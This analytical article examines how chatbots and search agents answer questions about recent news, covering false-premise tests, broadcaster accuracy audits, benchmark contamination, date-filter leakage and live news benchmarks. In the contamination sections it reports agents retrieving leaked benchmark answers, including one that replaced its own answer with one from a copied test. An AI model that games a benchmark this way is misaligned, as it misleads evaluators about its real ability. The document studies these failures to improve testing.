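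The scoring is another possible explanation. These questions had a sixth option, such as "Insufficient information to answer" or "None of the above", which was the correct choice in the Jackson example. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two members of the team, also calls the score "abstention" accuracy. Suppose a model detects that the question names the wrong Jackson, infers that the user means the father, and gives the father's birth name, Jesse Louis Burns. That would be an excellent answer in conversation, as long as the model mentioned the mix-up, but the test counts it as wrong. A model that fails to find the requested detail may choose "Insufficient information" and be marked right without having detected the mix-up.

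The totals imply that Claude flagged a false premise but still got the question wrong at least 32 times, since it flagged 78 false premises and got 46 questions right. Gemini did the same at least 25 times. Grok got at least 11 questions right without flagging the false premise. GPT-5 flagged the fewest false premises and got the fewest questions right. For users, flagging probably matters more than the score, because it gives them a reason to check the premise.

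### What a suspicious rule costs

Developers could make a model more suspicious of claims it doesn't recognise, but it would then reject more true claims as well as more false ones. Suppose users ask 1,000 questions about events after a model's cutoff, and the event happened in 900 cases but not in the other 100. The table compares five rules, using invented but plausible rates for the second, third and fifth.

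| Rule | False premises accepted (of 100) | True events denied (of 900) | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every premise | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Reject only very implausible premises | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| Reject anything surprising | 20 | 270 | 290 |
| Reject anything not in memory | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Search, then reject what the reports contradict | 20 | 18 | 38 |

The first four rules work without search. The more suspicious the rule, the more false premises it catches, but the more real events it denies. Because most premises are true, even a low error rate produces many wrong denials. The second rule rejects only 5% of the 900 true premises, but that is 45 wrong rejections, more than the 40 false premises it catches.

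In general, let *p* be the share of premises that are false, *h* the share of false premises that the rule rejects, and *f* the share of true premises that it rejects. Compared with accepting everything, the rule avoids *p* × *h* mistakes per question and adds (1 − *p*) × *f*. It is an improvement only if

*h* / *f* > (1 − *p*) / *p*.

Here *p* is 0.1, so a rule is worthwhile only if it is more than nine times as likely to reject a false premise as a true one. The ratio is 8 for the second rule, 2.7 for the third and 40 for the rule with search. If repeating a falsehood does twice as much harm as denying a real event, the required ratio falls to 4.5, which makes the second rule worthwhile but not the third.

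Search can reduce both kinds of mistake at once because it brings in evidence that doesn't depend on what the model already finds plausible. It works less well in the first minutes after an event, when there may be no reports to find. The model's answer should then be that it found no reports, not that nothing happened. The EBU describes a case where Perplexity confused the two. The Georgian broadcaster GPB asked it to answer, preferably from GPB's own website, whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Perplexity found nothing about a salute on the site and concluded that, according to the site, Musk had not made one.

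The example also shows that a fair test needs questions with both true and false premises. Otherwise, a model could get a perfect score by believing everything or by rejecting everything unfamiliar. Suzgun and colleagues used both kinds of question, but the answer options for the true ones didn't let a model deny the premise, so their results don't show which models would have denied a real event.

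### Why 45% and 90% can both be right

The EBU study's best-known finding is that 45% of the AI answers it examined had at least one significant problem. This seems to contradict the high scores from February.

Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which chatbot had produced them. They rated accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the chatbot had added opinions that readers might attribute to the broadcaster. An accuracy problem was "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader.

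The results differ partly because the EBU counted an answer as faulty if it failed on any of these criteria. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers, including those with no links and those whose links did not support the text. Only 20% of answers had a significant problem with accuracy, such as a misquotation. The closest figure from Suzgun and colleagues is the 29% of free responses that their graders marked wrong. So the EBU's result is better on accuracy alone, though its questions were often easier.

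The journalists also judged whole answers, while Suzgun and colleagues scored a single fact. If an answer makes ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A chatbot could then get 95% of individual facts right and still make a mistake in about 40% of its answers. Real mistakes aren't independent, and many are too small to count as significant, but an answer with many claims is still more likely to contain a significant mistake than an answer with one.

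Results also varied by question. Significant problems other than sourcing appeared in 40% of responses to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", which has no single factual answer, and in 9% of responses about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. In *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (2026), Jordaan describes the same pattern in more recent work, where chatbots can get the facts right and still fail on context and judgement.

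Gemini raised the average, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly with sourcing, while the other three chatbots averaged about 34%. The broadcasters had begun each question by asking for their own material to be used, as in "Use NPR sources where possible". The EBU suspects that this led Gemini to write phrases like "according to Radio France" without linking to Radio France. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. Gemini 3 Flash, a later model, gave a link in 98% of its answers in February 2026, so this problem may have shrunk.

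The EBU study generally tested older models. The free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, and Gemini ran on 2.5 Flash. The BBC had run a similar study in December 2024, and the share of answers to the BBC's own questions that had significant problems fell from 51% to 37% in six months. The comparison isn't exact because the earlier study used some paid versions, but the answers probably did improve.

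The EBU chose its questions well in advance, which excluded most breaking news. Even so, outdated information was one of the most common errors. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each answered "Who is the Pope?" with Francis, who had died on 21 April. One of ChatGPT's two citations was a Wikipedia page about Yle, the Finnish broadcaster that had asked the question. Copilot gave the date of Francis's death in the same answer, so it had probably found a current page but still named him as pope. Gemini gave no source and may never have searched. The study did not collect tool logs, so neither explanation is certain.

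The broadcasters' study also gives weaker evidence about differences between languages than the February test. The share of answers with significant problems ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another, but each broadcaster used its own journalists, and some were probably stricter than others. The broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome, since they want AI companies to pay more attention to how chatbots use their work. Answers in English were more likely to include at least one link, however, and this difference is better supported because it comes from a simple count.

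People looking up a single fact from today's news can expect a good model with search to get it right most of the time, but those relying on a whole answer, including its attributions, should expect problems much more often.

### A later test with known falsehoods

Chatbots did better in a more recent test of false premises. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, August 2026) describes an experiment by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They based their questions on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than ordinary search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

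*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test of six chatbots and four search engines on 30 questions. One question was "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" Russia had shelled the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a thousand-year-old monastery, in June, and Kremlin-aligned accounts had blamed Ukraine. All six chatbots caught the false premise.

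The contrast with GPT-5's 19% in February may partly reflect newer models, but the falsehoods were also easier to check. When a government spreads a false story, journalists usually write about it, so a search for the monastery will find articles that reject the Russian version. No journalist had denied that Jesse Jackson Jr. had died at 84, because a language model had only just made up the claim. A chatbot had to notice for itself that the reports were about someone else. Ordinary users make similar errors when they mix up two names or dates, so the February test is probably the better guide to how chatbots handle them.

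The NPR experiment also used only false stories, so it doesn't show whether the same chatbots would have accepted a true one that sounded just as unlikely, such as the capture of a president by foreign troops.

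## How remembered or leaked answers inflate search benchmarks

In February, Suzgun and colleagues tested four models with search switched off, and the models still got more than half of their news questions right. Benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, mostly contain older questions, so memory can contribute even more to a benchmark score. A model with search may also find a copy of the test online, including the answers. Either way, the score goes up even though the model is no better at finding new information, which people need when the news changes.

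### Three ways to score without finding the answer

Suppose a benchmark asks who runs company X, and the answer key lists Ms Lund. Training contamination means the benchmark's questions and answers were in the model's training data. Broad memory means the model never saw the benchmark in training but learned the answer from ordinary text, such as a news report on Lund's appointment. Search-time contamination means the model searches during the test and finds a page containing the benchmark's question and answer, or clues from the benchmark.

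In principle, a tester can tell the three apart:

| | Closed-book score on the benchmark | Closed-book score on new questions about equally old facts | Tool log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training contamination | high | lower | nothing unusual |
| Broad memory | high | about as high | nothing unusual |
| Search-time contamination | no effect | no effect | a page with the benchmark's answers or clues to them |

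Broad knowledge remembered from training is different from leaked answers, and it helps users when they ask about things that don't change. But it includes nothing about events after the training cutoff, so a benchmark that rewards it will overestimate how well a model handles news.

### How much of BrowseComp a model can answer from memory

OpenAI's BrowseComp (2025) is one of the best-known tests for search agents, models that run many searches on their own before answering. Each of its 1,266 questions identifies its answer through a chain of indirect clues. One asks for the name of a school that held a three-day event in 2002 and a graduation ceremony in 2003. The clues concern past facts, so a model with enough knowledge could answer without searching.

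*LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026) measured how often models can answer BrowseComp questions without searching. Six recent models from Chinese companies tried the questions with all tools removed. Each had four tries per question, and a question counted as solved if any try was right. Scores ranged from about 20% to 44.5%, with MiniMax M2.5 scoring highest. Kimi K2.6 reached 62% on a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp.

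These figures are higher than a single try would give. MiniMax's 44.5% in four tries implies a success rate per try between about 14% and 44.5%. The rate would be 14% if it had the same chance on every question, because 1 − 0.86⁴ is about 0.45, and 44.5% if it always solved the same questions. The prompt also told the models to make their best educated guess when uncertain, but most answers are specific names that a model would rarely guess by luck, so even 14% implies a lot of relevant knowledge.

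The paper attributes the scores mainly to broad memory and calls the resulting habit "intrinsic knowledge dependence". But it does not compare BrowseComp with new questions about equally old facts, so training contamination could explain some of the right answers. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that BrowseComp answers have leaked into public data. MiniMax is the most suspicious case because it scored nearly twice as high as any other model on the same questions.

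One way to discount memory is to measure how much tools raise a model's score. *REDSearcher* (2026), a paper on training search agents, calls this gain more diagnostic than the final score. On BrowseComp, tools added 28.5 points to MiniMax's closed-book score and 49.4 points to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. But MiniMax had less left to gain because its closed-book score was higher. If *c* is the closed-book score and *w* the score with tools, the share of errors that search removed is (*w* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). That share is 51% for MiniMax and 62% for DeepSeek, a much smaller difference than the raw gains suggest. The questions MiniMax couldn't answer from memory were probably also harder.

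The same check shows how little some benchmarks depend on search. Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 difficult questions by subject experts, is a common test for search agents. With tools, MiniMax scored only 5.8 points higher on it, ByteDance's Seed 2.0 scored 8 points higher and Kimi K2.6 scored 9 points higher.

### When the supporting pages are missing

*LiveBrowseComp* next tested what agents do when they can search but can't find the answer. It used *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a version of *BrowseComp* in which agents search a fixed collection of documents instead of the live web. According to *CORE* (2026), the collection has 100,195 documents for 830 questions and includes many "hard negatives", pages that look relevant but don't help. *LiveBrowseComp* deleted every document that supported a right answer and kept the rest.

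All six models scored lower with this crippled search than when they answered from memory with no search at all. Their average fell from 26.1% to 6.2%. MiniMax fell from 44.5% to 8.0%, and Kimi K2.6 scored lowest with crippled search, at 2.3%.

The paper takes this as evidence that agents start with an answer and use the web mainly to confirm it. The result only partly fits that description, because an agent searching only for confirmation could have kept its remembered answer when it found none, and these agents mostly didn't. Perhaps the lookalike pages led them to change their answers. That would match *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, where wrong answers in search results often replaced correct ones from memory.

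The instructions may also have contributed to the lost answers. The closed-book prompt urged models to commit to a guess, while the default search prompt asked for a rigorous investigation that cross-checks credible sources. A model that follows the search prompt and finds nothing has good reason not to give a name it only remembers. The test counts that as a failure, but many users would prefer it. Counting how many of the lost answers were wrong names and how many were admissions of failure would help show whether the instructions mattered.

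Whether a model should give up a remembered answer also depends on the kind of fact. Giving up a school's name from 2003 is a mistake, but a model should doubt its memory of who runs a company today if it finds no support for that name.

### Where the queries come from

The researchers also traced the key information in each search query to where it first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries contained information from the model's own reasoning rather than from a search result, and the share rose above 60% in later rounds. When a search returned a document that supported the answer, the models used it within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time.

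The low use of good documents is the more worrying figure, because it means finding the right page often isn't enough. The origin of the queries is harder to interpret, because a query can come from a model's reasoning without coming from its memory of the answer. Someone looking for the school might reason that a three-day event in 2002 was probably a conference, and search for conferences without knowing the answer. The share of queries that come from reasoning may also rise in later rounds just because the agent has used up the leads from its earlier results.

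The number of steps an agent takes is a better sign of whether it is relying on memory. On BrowseComp, agents solved a distinct group of questions in very few steps, as one would expect if they already suspected the answer and only needed to check it. Such a group was largely absent from a set of new questions.

### 335 questions from a 90-day window

*LiveBrowseComp* introduced those new questions as a benchmark that models cannot answer from memory. Each of the 335 questions depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the researchers built the set. They started from six constantly updated databases covering world news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes. They dropped facts that might still change, such as a film's total earnings, and events that were too well known, since companies can add major news to a model soon after it happens.

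Annotators then turned the remaining events into questions. To qualify, they had to solve at least two of ten BrowseComp questions using only web search, spending at least two hours on a question before giving up. The answer to a new question had to be a short, unique string that did not appear in the first three pages of results for the question's text. The answer could be old, as long as finding it required new information. For example, one question starts from a software vulnerability disclosed in 2026 and leads, through a comparison of severity scores, to an older flaw of the same type in an email marketing tool. The answer is the year of the older flaw, 2020.

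Every question then went through three checks:

- Reviewers followed the chain of evidence and looked for other valid answers. To get candidates, the researchers had four models attempt each question eight times with search.
- Three other annotators tried to solve it. If any of them succeeded within 30 minutes, the researchers discarded it as too easy.
- Reviewers searched for older pages that could replace the recent ones. If they could replace all of them, the question did not really depend on new information and had to go.

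Without tools, all the models scored below 2% on the finished set. With search, eleven models' scores, averaged over four tries, ranged from 28.0% (MiniMax M2.5) to 43.2% (GPT-5.4). The same models had scored between 51% and 77% on BrowseComp. The abstract reports a drop of 25 to 40 points, but the drops calculated from the paper's scores range from 13.8 to 35.8 points and average about 29.

A separate group of annotators found the two sets about equally hard, solving 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones in similar amounts of time. The paper concludes that the models scored lower on the new questions because they could no longer rely on memory, not because the questions were harder.

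### Recency, obscurity or something else

That conclusion is probably right in part, but memory of the answers can't explain the whole drop. For six of the models, the paper reports all the necessary figures:

| | Closed-book, any of four tries | BrowseComp with search | New questions with search | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 |
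| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 |

GLM 5.1 could recall 23.3% of the answers in four tries. Losing all of those questions would have lowered its score by 23.3 points, but it fell by 34.1. Every other model except MiniMax also dropped by more than its closed-book score. MiniMax had by far the highest closed-book score but dropped about as much as the others.

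Partial knowledge, which a closed-book test doesn't measure, could account for some of the remaining drop. A model may not know the answer to a BrowseComp question but still recognise one of the people or places in the clues, which shortens the search.

Obscurity is another possible cause. The researchers chose the new questions to cover facts that were both recent and little known, so a low score could mean that models are bad at new facts, obscure facts, or both. Comparing subjects offers a rough test, because the researchers favoured films and games with hardly any votes or ratings, but sports finals, championships and matches with more than 50,000 spectators. All eleven models scored higher on sports than on the set as a whole, averaging 47% against 36%. This suggests that obscurity lowers scores, although there may be few sports questions and sports results are easy to look up. The sports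 average was still well below the 64% that the same models averaged on BrowseComp.

Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent built the benchmark EvoBrowseComp using new facts that didn't have to be obscure. Software agents searched the web for facts from 2026, checked that they were credible, and combined them with older, little-known clues into 400 English and 400 Chinese questions. Claude Opus 4.8 got 46.2% of the English questions right with tools and 9.0% without, while people solved 22% of a sample within two hours. Three other models scored 23 to 28 points lower on the English questions than on BrowseComp. That drop is similar to the one in *LiveBrowseComp*, so a large drop doesn't require the new facts to be obscure.

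But the comparison is loose, because the BrowseComp scores come from the companies' own reports and Tencent's test stopped models after 40 tool calls. DeepSeek-V4-Flash at maximum reasoning effort hit that limit on three quarters of the English questions and scored worse than it did with no reasoning. The questions are also deliberately vague about what they describe, which makes them hard no matter how old they are.

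A closed-book score of a few percent doesn't prove that a model remembered the answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out in December 2025, so it can't have learned facts from 2026, yet it got 6% of EvoBrowseComp's English questions and 10% of its Chinese ones right without tools. These correct answers must be lucky guesses or come from questions that don't need the new facts. The model also wrote the questions, which may have improved its guesses.

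A cleaner experiment would draw pairs of questions from the same source and filter them the same way, for example questions about little-known films released shortly before and shortly after a model's cutoff. If the model did equally badly on both, the reason would be obscurity, whereas worse results on only the later films would be due to recency.

The human comparison shows only that the new questions aren't harder for a person with a browser, so it doesn't replace this experiment. The agents used one search service and a tool that converted pages to text, and these may handle small, recently created pages less well than a person does.

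### One model behind the new ranking

*LiveBrowseComp* also concludes that a model's rank on older benchmarks no longer predicts how well it searches. Rankings on BrowseComp had a correlation of 0.87 with rankings on its Chinese counterpart, but 0.74 with rankings on the new questions. This difference is due to one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, which came last of eleven on BrowseComp and sixth on the new questions. Without it, the correlations calculated from the paper's scores are 0.86 for the Chinese benchmark and 0.92 for the new questions, so BrowseComp predicts the new ranking slightly better.

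There are also reasons to doubt DeepSeek-V3.2's unusual result. Its BrowseComp scores in the paper, 51.4% in English and 65.0% in Chinese, exactly match DeepSeek's published scores, so they may come from the company's setup instead of the one the paper used for its new questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 also did much worse than GLM-5 on Tencent's English questions (23% against 39%), although it beat GLM-5 by nine points in *LiveBrowseComp*. There is good evidence that scores fall on new facts, but only weak evidence that the order of the models changes.

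### Copies of the test on the web

Search-time contamination happens when an agent finds a benchmark's answers online during the test, regardless of what its model has learned. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three of Perplexity's search agents on Humanity's Last Exam in May and June 2025. The exam's makers restrict access to the questions on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, but other users had uploaded unrestricted copies. Each agent retrieved such a copy for about 3% of the questions. In one case, the agent worked out an answer, compared it with a different answer in the copy, and submitted the one from the copy.

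One agent's accuracy was over 10 points higher on these questions than on the rest, and another's was 20 points higher. To check whether the questions were simply easier, Han and colleagues ran them again with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points, the total score changes by only half a point, because so few questions were involved. Han and colleagues point out that small margins can still matter, since OpenAI's o3 led its o4-mini by only 2.2 points on this exam.

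The 3% figure is approximate because the software flagged any Hugging Face address containing "hle", the exam's abbreviation. It would wrongly flag an address containing the word "athletes" and miss copies of the exam on other sites. The figure also covers only Perplexity's agents. Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

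Han and colleagues then limited the search to pages published before each benchmark's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam were lower than with normal search, most clearly for Perplexity's Deep Research agent, but still well above those without search. Pages published after the release had evidently helped. Some may have discussed the exam's questions, but others may have been ordinary new pages that an agent can legitimately use, so the drop does not measure contamination alone.

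An agent can find a copy of a benchmark in its search results without reading the answer. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes between searches that return a benchmark-related address, pages that contain the text of the question, and pages that contain both question and answer. The researchers tested an agent from Alibaba on six medical benchmarks. Benchmark-related addresses had no consistent effect on accuracy, which was higher with them on four benchmarks and lower on two. Pages with the answer had a large effect. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent's provisional answer was right 19% of the time before it opened such a page and 79% just afterwards.

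The agent found the answers to nearly a quarter of the MedMCQA questions this way. But it also got about 85% of the other questions right, so the leaks probably raised its total by only two or three points. Wang and colleagues say the effect was at most 4% for a subset of Humanity's Last Exam. This seems too high, because the agent found leaked answers to only 3 of the 149 questions in that subset, which could have added two points at most.

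Search can often turn up leaked answers but raise a model's score only slightly, and Google's Gemini Deep Research is the most extreme example. It opened a page containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from another medical benchmark, MedQA, yet it scored 99% with search and 97% without. When exam questions have been on the web for years, a model may have already learned the answers in training.

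The leaked answers were often on study sites and forums, which a block on Hugging Face does not cover. Restricting an agent to scholarly sources doesn't solve the problem either. The company Valyu's agent, which seems to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers to the 100 MedQA questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on a benchmark built from PubMed articles.

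### Traces of earlier searches

Anthropic reported a newer way for information to leak in 2026, after examining how Claude Opus 4.6 had answered BrowseComp questions. Some commercial websites automatically create a permanent page for each visitor's search, with the query in its address, and search engines can index these pages. An agent that looks for the school from 2003 on such a site may leave behind an address containing "three-day event 2002 graduation 2003". The next agent to attempt the question is likely to try similar words and may find the page.

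One agent recognised traces of earlier agents' searches, writing that "Multiple AI agents have previously searched for this same puzzle" and noting that the pages were not real matches. Such a trace typically contains a fragment of the question or an earlier agent's guess, so it can mislead as easily as help. The model may also infer from it that the question belongs to a test.

This can happen without anyone uploading anything, and every run of the benchmark can add more traces. Anthropic found that blocking particular addresses was not enough, because ordinary shopping sites can generate new ones at any time.

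The leaks Anthropic has detected so far have hardly affected its scores. In a corrected report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic flagged 11 BrowseComp questions that a team of agents had solved in unintended ways. It updated its blocklist and reran those questions, and the agents still got 8 of the 11 right. The overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. These figures cover only the leaks that Anthropic's software caught and do not measure how many answers the model had memorized.

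### Why date filters let later pages through

Date filters, which can be used to keep copies of a test and later news out of search results, often let through pages that reveal the answer. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, using 393 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. They told Google to return only pages from before each question opened, and collected about 100 pages per question. At least one page gave away the outcome for 41% of the questions with Google and 55% with DuckDuckGo.

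Later information got past the filter in four ways:

| Route | Example |
|---|---|
| The site updated an old page | a missile database first published in 2017, with launches up to 2023 |
| The page displays links to newer articles | a 2016 article next to a headline about a missile launch in December 2023 |
| The page has a wrong date | a page "last updated" in 2020 that mentions Finland joining NATO in 2023 |
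| The page leaves something out | a timeline of US–Iran conflict up to 2025 that contains no war, for a question about whether one would start by 2024 |

To measure the effect, they had a model forecast 93 questions for which the filter had let the outcome through. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. With clean pages the model scored 0.24, no better than without search. With pages that leaked strong hints or the outcome itself, it scored 0.11. This is a worst case, since they chose these questions because of the leaks.

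Han and colleagues used Perplexity's filter, which also relies on dates stored with each page and may let through pages without a date. Their experiment could therefore have missed some contamination and excluded some legitimate pages.

*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) explains why a better date stamp wouldn't keep later information out of search results. Yahoo Finance's page of historical prices for Apple keeps the same address and an old index date, but its table extends to the day someone opens it. The paper's solution is a language model that reads each search result and removes anything from after the cutoff, such as the final score of a match the agent is supposed to predict. *FutureSim* (2026) takes the stricter approach of replacing live search with saved copies of news articles, which the software releases day by day.

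### What each safeguard misses

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Canary string, a unique marker that lets developers keep a test out of training data | training contamination | copies from which someone has cut the marker |
| Restricted access to the test | training and search-time contamination | copies that someone with access uploads elsewhere |
| Closed-book run | training contamination and broad memory | which of the two is to blame; help from partial knowledge |
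| New questions about recent facts | training contamination and broad memory | models with later cutoffs; leaks after publication |
| Blocklist of websites | search-time contamination | copies on other sites; traces of searches |
| Review of the agent's steps after the run | search-time contamination | leaks that the reviewer overlooks |
| Date filter | search-time contamination | updated, misdated and undated pages |
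| Fixed document collection | search-time contamination | broad memory; how well the agent searches the live web |

Checking for leaked answers after a run can be fairly accurate. Wang and colleagues used a language model to do this on one medical benchmark, and it found 83% of the leaked answers that people had identified, with no false alarms. Testers can then rerun the flagged questions with the leak blocked or, more strictly, count them as wrong.

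In July 2026, Anthropic combined several of these safeguards for Claude Opus 5. On Humanity's Last Exam, it blocked sites known to discuss the questions, had another Claude model review every transcript, and counted answers as wrong if a leak was confirmed. On BrowseComp, where a team of ten agents reached 93.6%, it scanned the runs afterwards and counted answers to flagged questions as wrong. These steps address search-time contamination. Anthropic also published Humanity's Last Exam scores without tools, so readers can see what search added. It published BrowseComp scores only with tools, so readers can't tell how much of the 93.6% came from memory.

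New questions are the best protection against remembered answers, but that protection is temporary. The recent facts in *LiveBrowseComp*'s published examples date from early 2026. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 have later cutoffs, so both may have learned such facts in training. The questions from *LiveBrowseComp* and EvoBrowseComp are also on Hugging Face, where an agent may find them. Wang and colleagues plan to replace outdated EvoBrowseComp questions only once a year, because new facts are scarce and building the set took about 40,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Testers should rerun the questions without tools before relying on either benchmark for a current model, or on older tests of current facts such as FreshQA and SealQA.

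## Building a news test that stays new

A live benchmark stays ahead of newer models' training data by regularly replacing its questions with ones about recent events.

### Renewing the answers or the questions

It takes less work to keep the questions and update only the answers. *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) does this with FreshQA, a set of 600 questions. Some answers never change, some change over several years and some within about a year. The remaining questions contain a false premise. "Which game won the Spiel des Jahres award most recently?" can be reused every year if someone updates the answer key. In April 2023, the best model without search got 46% right, even though the graders overlooked errors in minor details.

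*RealTime QA* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022) replaced its questions every week. Each Saturday, the researchers posted about 30 multiple-choice questions from the news quizzes of CNN, USA Today and The Week, and developers had until the next Saturday to submit answers. Over the first year, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 67% with Google results and 45% without. People had to keep the test running each week, and according to *NeoQA* (2025), its data end in January 2024.

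### How LiveNewsBench makes its questions

Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026), in *LiveNewsBench*, automated nearly all of this work:

1. **Events.** The software takes major news events from Wikipedia's archive of current events.
2. **Articles.** GPT-4.1 turns Wikipedia's summary of each event into a search query. The software looks for articles from about 100 news outlets, published between 3 days before the event and 11 days after it. It adds the articles Wikipedia cites and downloads archived copies. GPT-4.1 then removes articles about other subjects, which leaves an average of 5.3 per event.
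3. **Questions.** GPT-5.1 reads the articles, drafts several questions with short factual answers, and picks the best one. A question must require more than one article. Its answer must not have been available before January 2025 and must not be likely to change.
4. **Answer check.** GPT-5.1 answers the question again from the same articles. If the two answers differ, the software drops the question.
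5. **Rule check.** GPT-5.1 compares the question with a reworded version of the rules.
6. **Human check.** One of the researchers accepts or rejects questions, without editing them, until 200 have passed.

The human check matters because the researcher rejected about 15% of the questions that had passed every automatic check. An outside researcher who reviewed 100 of the same questions rejected 19% and agreed with the first reviewer on 92%. Two people rejecting questions at random at these rates would agree on about 72%, so the agreement is good but less impressive than it sounds.

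GPT-5.1 writes the questions, answers them and checks them, so a mistake it makes consistently can go unnoticed until the human check. The answer check also removes questions that are too hard for GPT-5.1 even when it has the articles.

The first release covers events from May to December 2025. The test set has 340 questions from November and December, including the 200 verified ones. Developers can use the 170 questions from October to tune their systems and the 600 or so older ones to train models. The whole release cost about $700. Zhang and colleagues promise a new release every quarter and expect to keep verifying questions by hand for at least two years if there is enough interest.

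### What models can answer without searching

Zhang and colleagues tested the leading models with search removed, on their own 200 verified questions and on a recent version of FreshQA:

| Closed-book score | LiveNewsBench | FreshQA, all questions | FreshQA, fast-changing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 72.2% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5% | 74.3% | 46.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | 70.8% | 42.9% |
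| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 10.0% | 61.0% | 40.9% |

The middle column makes FreshQA look weaker than it is. Half of its original test questions have a fixed answer or a false premise, and a good model should get many of those right without searching. The last column is the fairer comparison, and its scores are still about twice the LiveNewsBench scores or more. A question can stay in the fast-changing group even if its answer hasn't changed since the model's cutoff. Vu and colleagues point out that an old answer can also become right again. *Succession* had won the latest Emmy for best drama when they wrote, and it had also won in 2020.

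Some of the models' correct answers on LiveNewsBench are good guesses. One question asked which US agency carried out a strike on a Venezuelan dock in September 2025. GPT-5.2 and several other models correctly inferred it was the CIA, given the agency's long history of covert operations abroad. New questions can therefore lower the closed-book score, but probably not to zero.

### Scores with search, and calls in the wrong format

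For the tests with search, Zhang and colleagues built a simple framework in which every model uses the same search engine and can send up to five queries and open up to five pages before it answers. Thirteen models scored between 11.0% (Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model) and 84.5% (DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning). OpenAI's own search service, tested separately, reached 90%. With only 200 questions, a score of 84.5% has a margin of error of about five points, so DeepSeek's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, both at 82%, could be due to chance.

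Kimi K2 Thinking scored only 48%, but not necessarily because it was bad at searching. According to the logs, it failed to write its search or page requests in the required format in 44% of the samples, compared with 0.5% for Claude and DeepSeek. If Kimi got all of those samples wrong, it answered 86% of the rest correctly (48 out of every 56), about as good as the leaders. The true figure may be lower, since Kimi could have recovered from some of the errors or answered from memory.

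Poor results may come partly from the framework. In Gurram's experiment, one open model called tools far more often when it could use its built-in format. When Zhang and colleagues allowed only one search, Kimi scored 7.5%, about half its score with no search. They explain that some open models ignored the limit and produced output that the framework counted as a failure.

The drop in Claude's score from 82% with up to five searches to 67% with up to seven has no such explanation. Chance is unlikely to produce a 15-point drop on 200 questions, and a model allowed more searches shouldn't do worse. A fault in one of the runs seems more likely, and repeating both could show whether there was one.

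Zhang and colleagues also ran six of the models on all 340 test questions and found similar scores and the same ranking as on the 200 verified questions, which they take as evidence that the automatic checks are good enough. But the 340 include those 200, so the results had to be similar. The two sets of scores imply that Gemini 3 Pro got about 73% of the other 140 questions right, compared with 60.5% of the verified ones. On the 140 alone, it would have ranked second instead of fourth.

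### Testing a model and testing a product

Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 through the search services that OpenAI and Anthropic sell to developers. GPT-5.2 did much better there than in the researchers' framework, and Claude did much worse.

In August 2026, Braintrust, which sells software for testing AI systems, made the same kind of comparison with newer models. Its *You.com vs built-in web search* (2026) used 1,329 LiveNewsBench questions and a shared search tool from You.com.

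| | No search | Shared search tool | Maker's own search service |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (Zhang and colleagues) | 21.5% | 74.0% | 90.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Zhang and colleagues) | 13.0% | 82.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (Braintrust) | 50.7% | 84.8% | 81.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Braintrust) | 24.7% | 79.2% | 78.8% |

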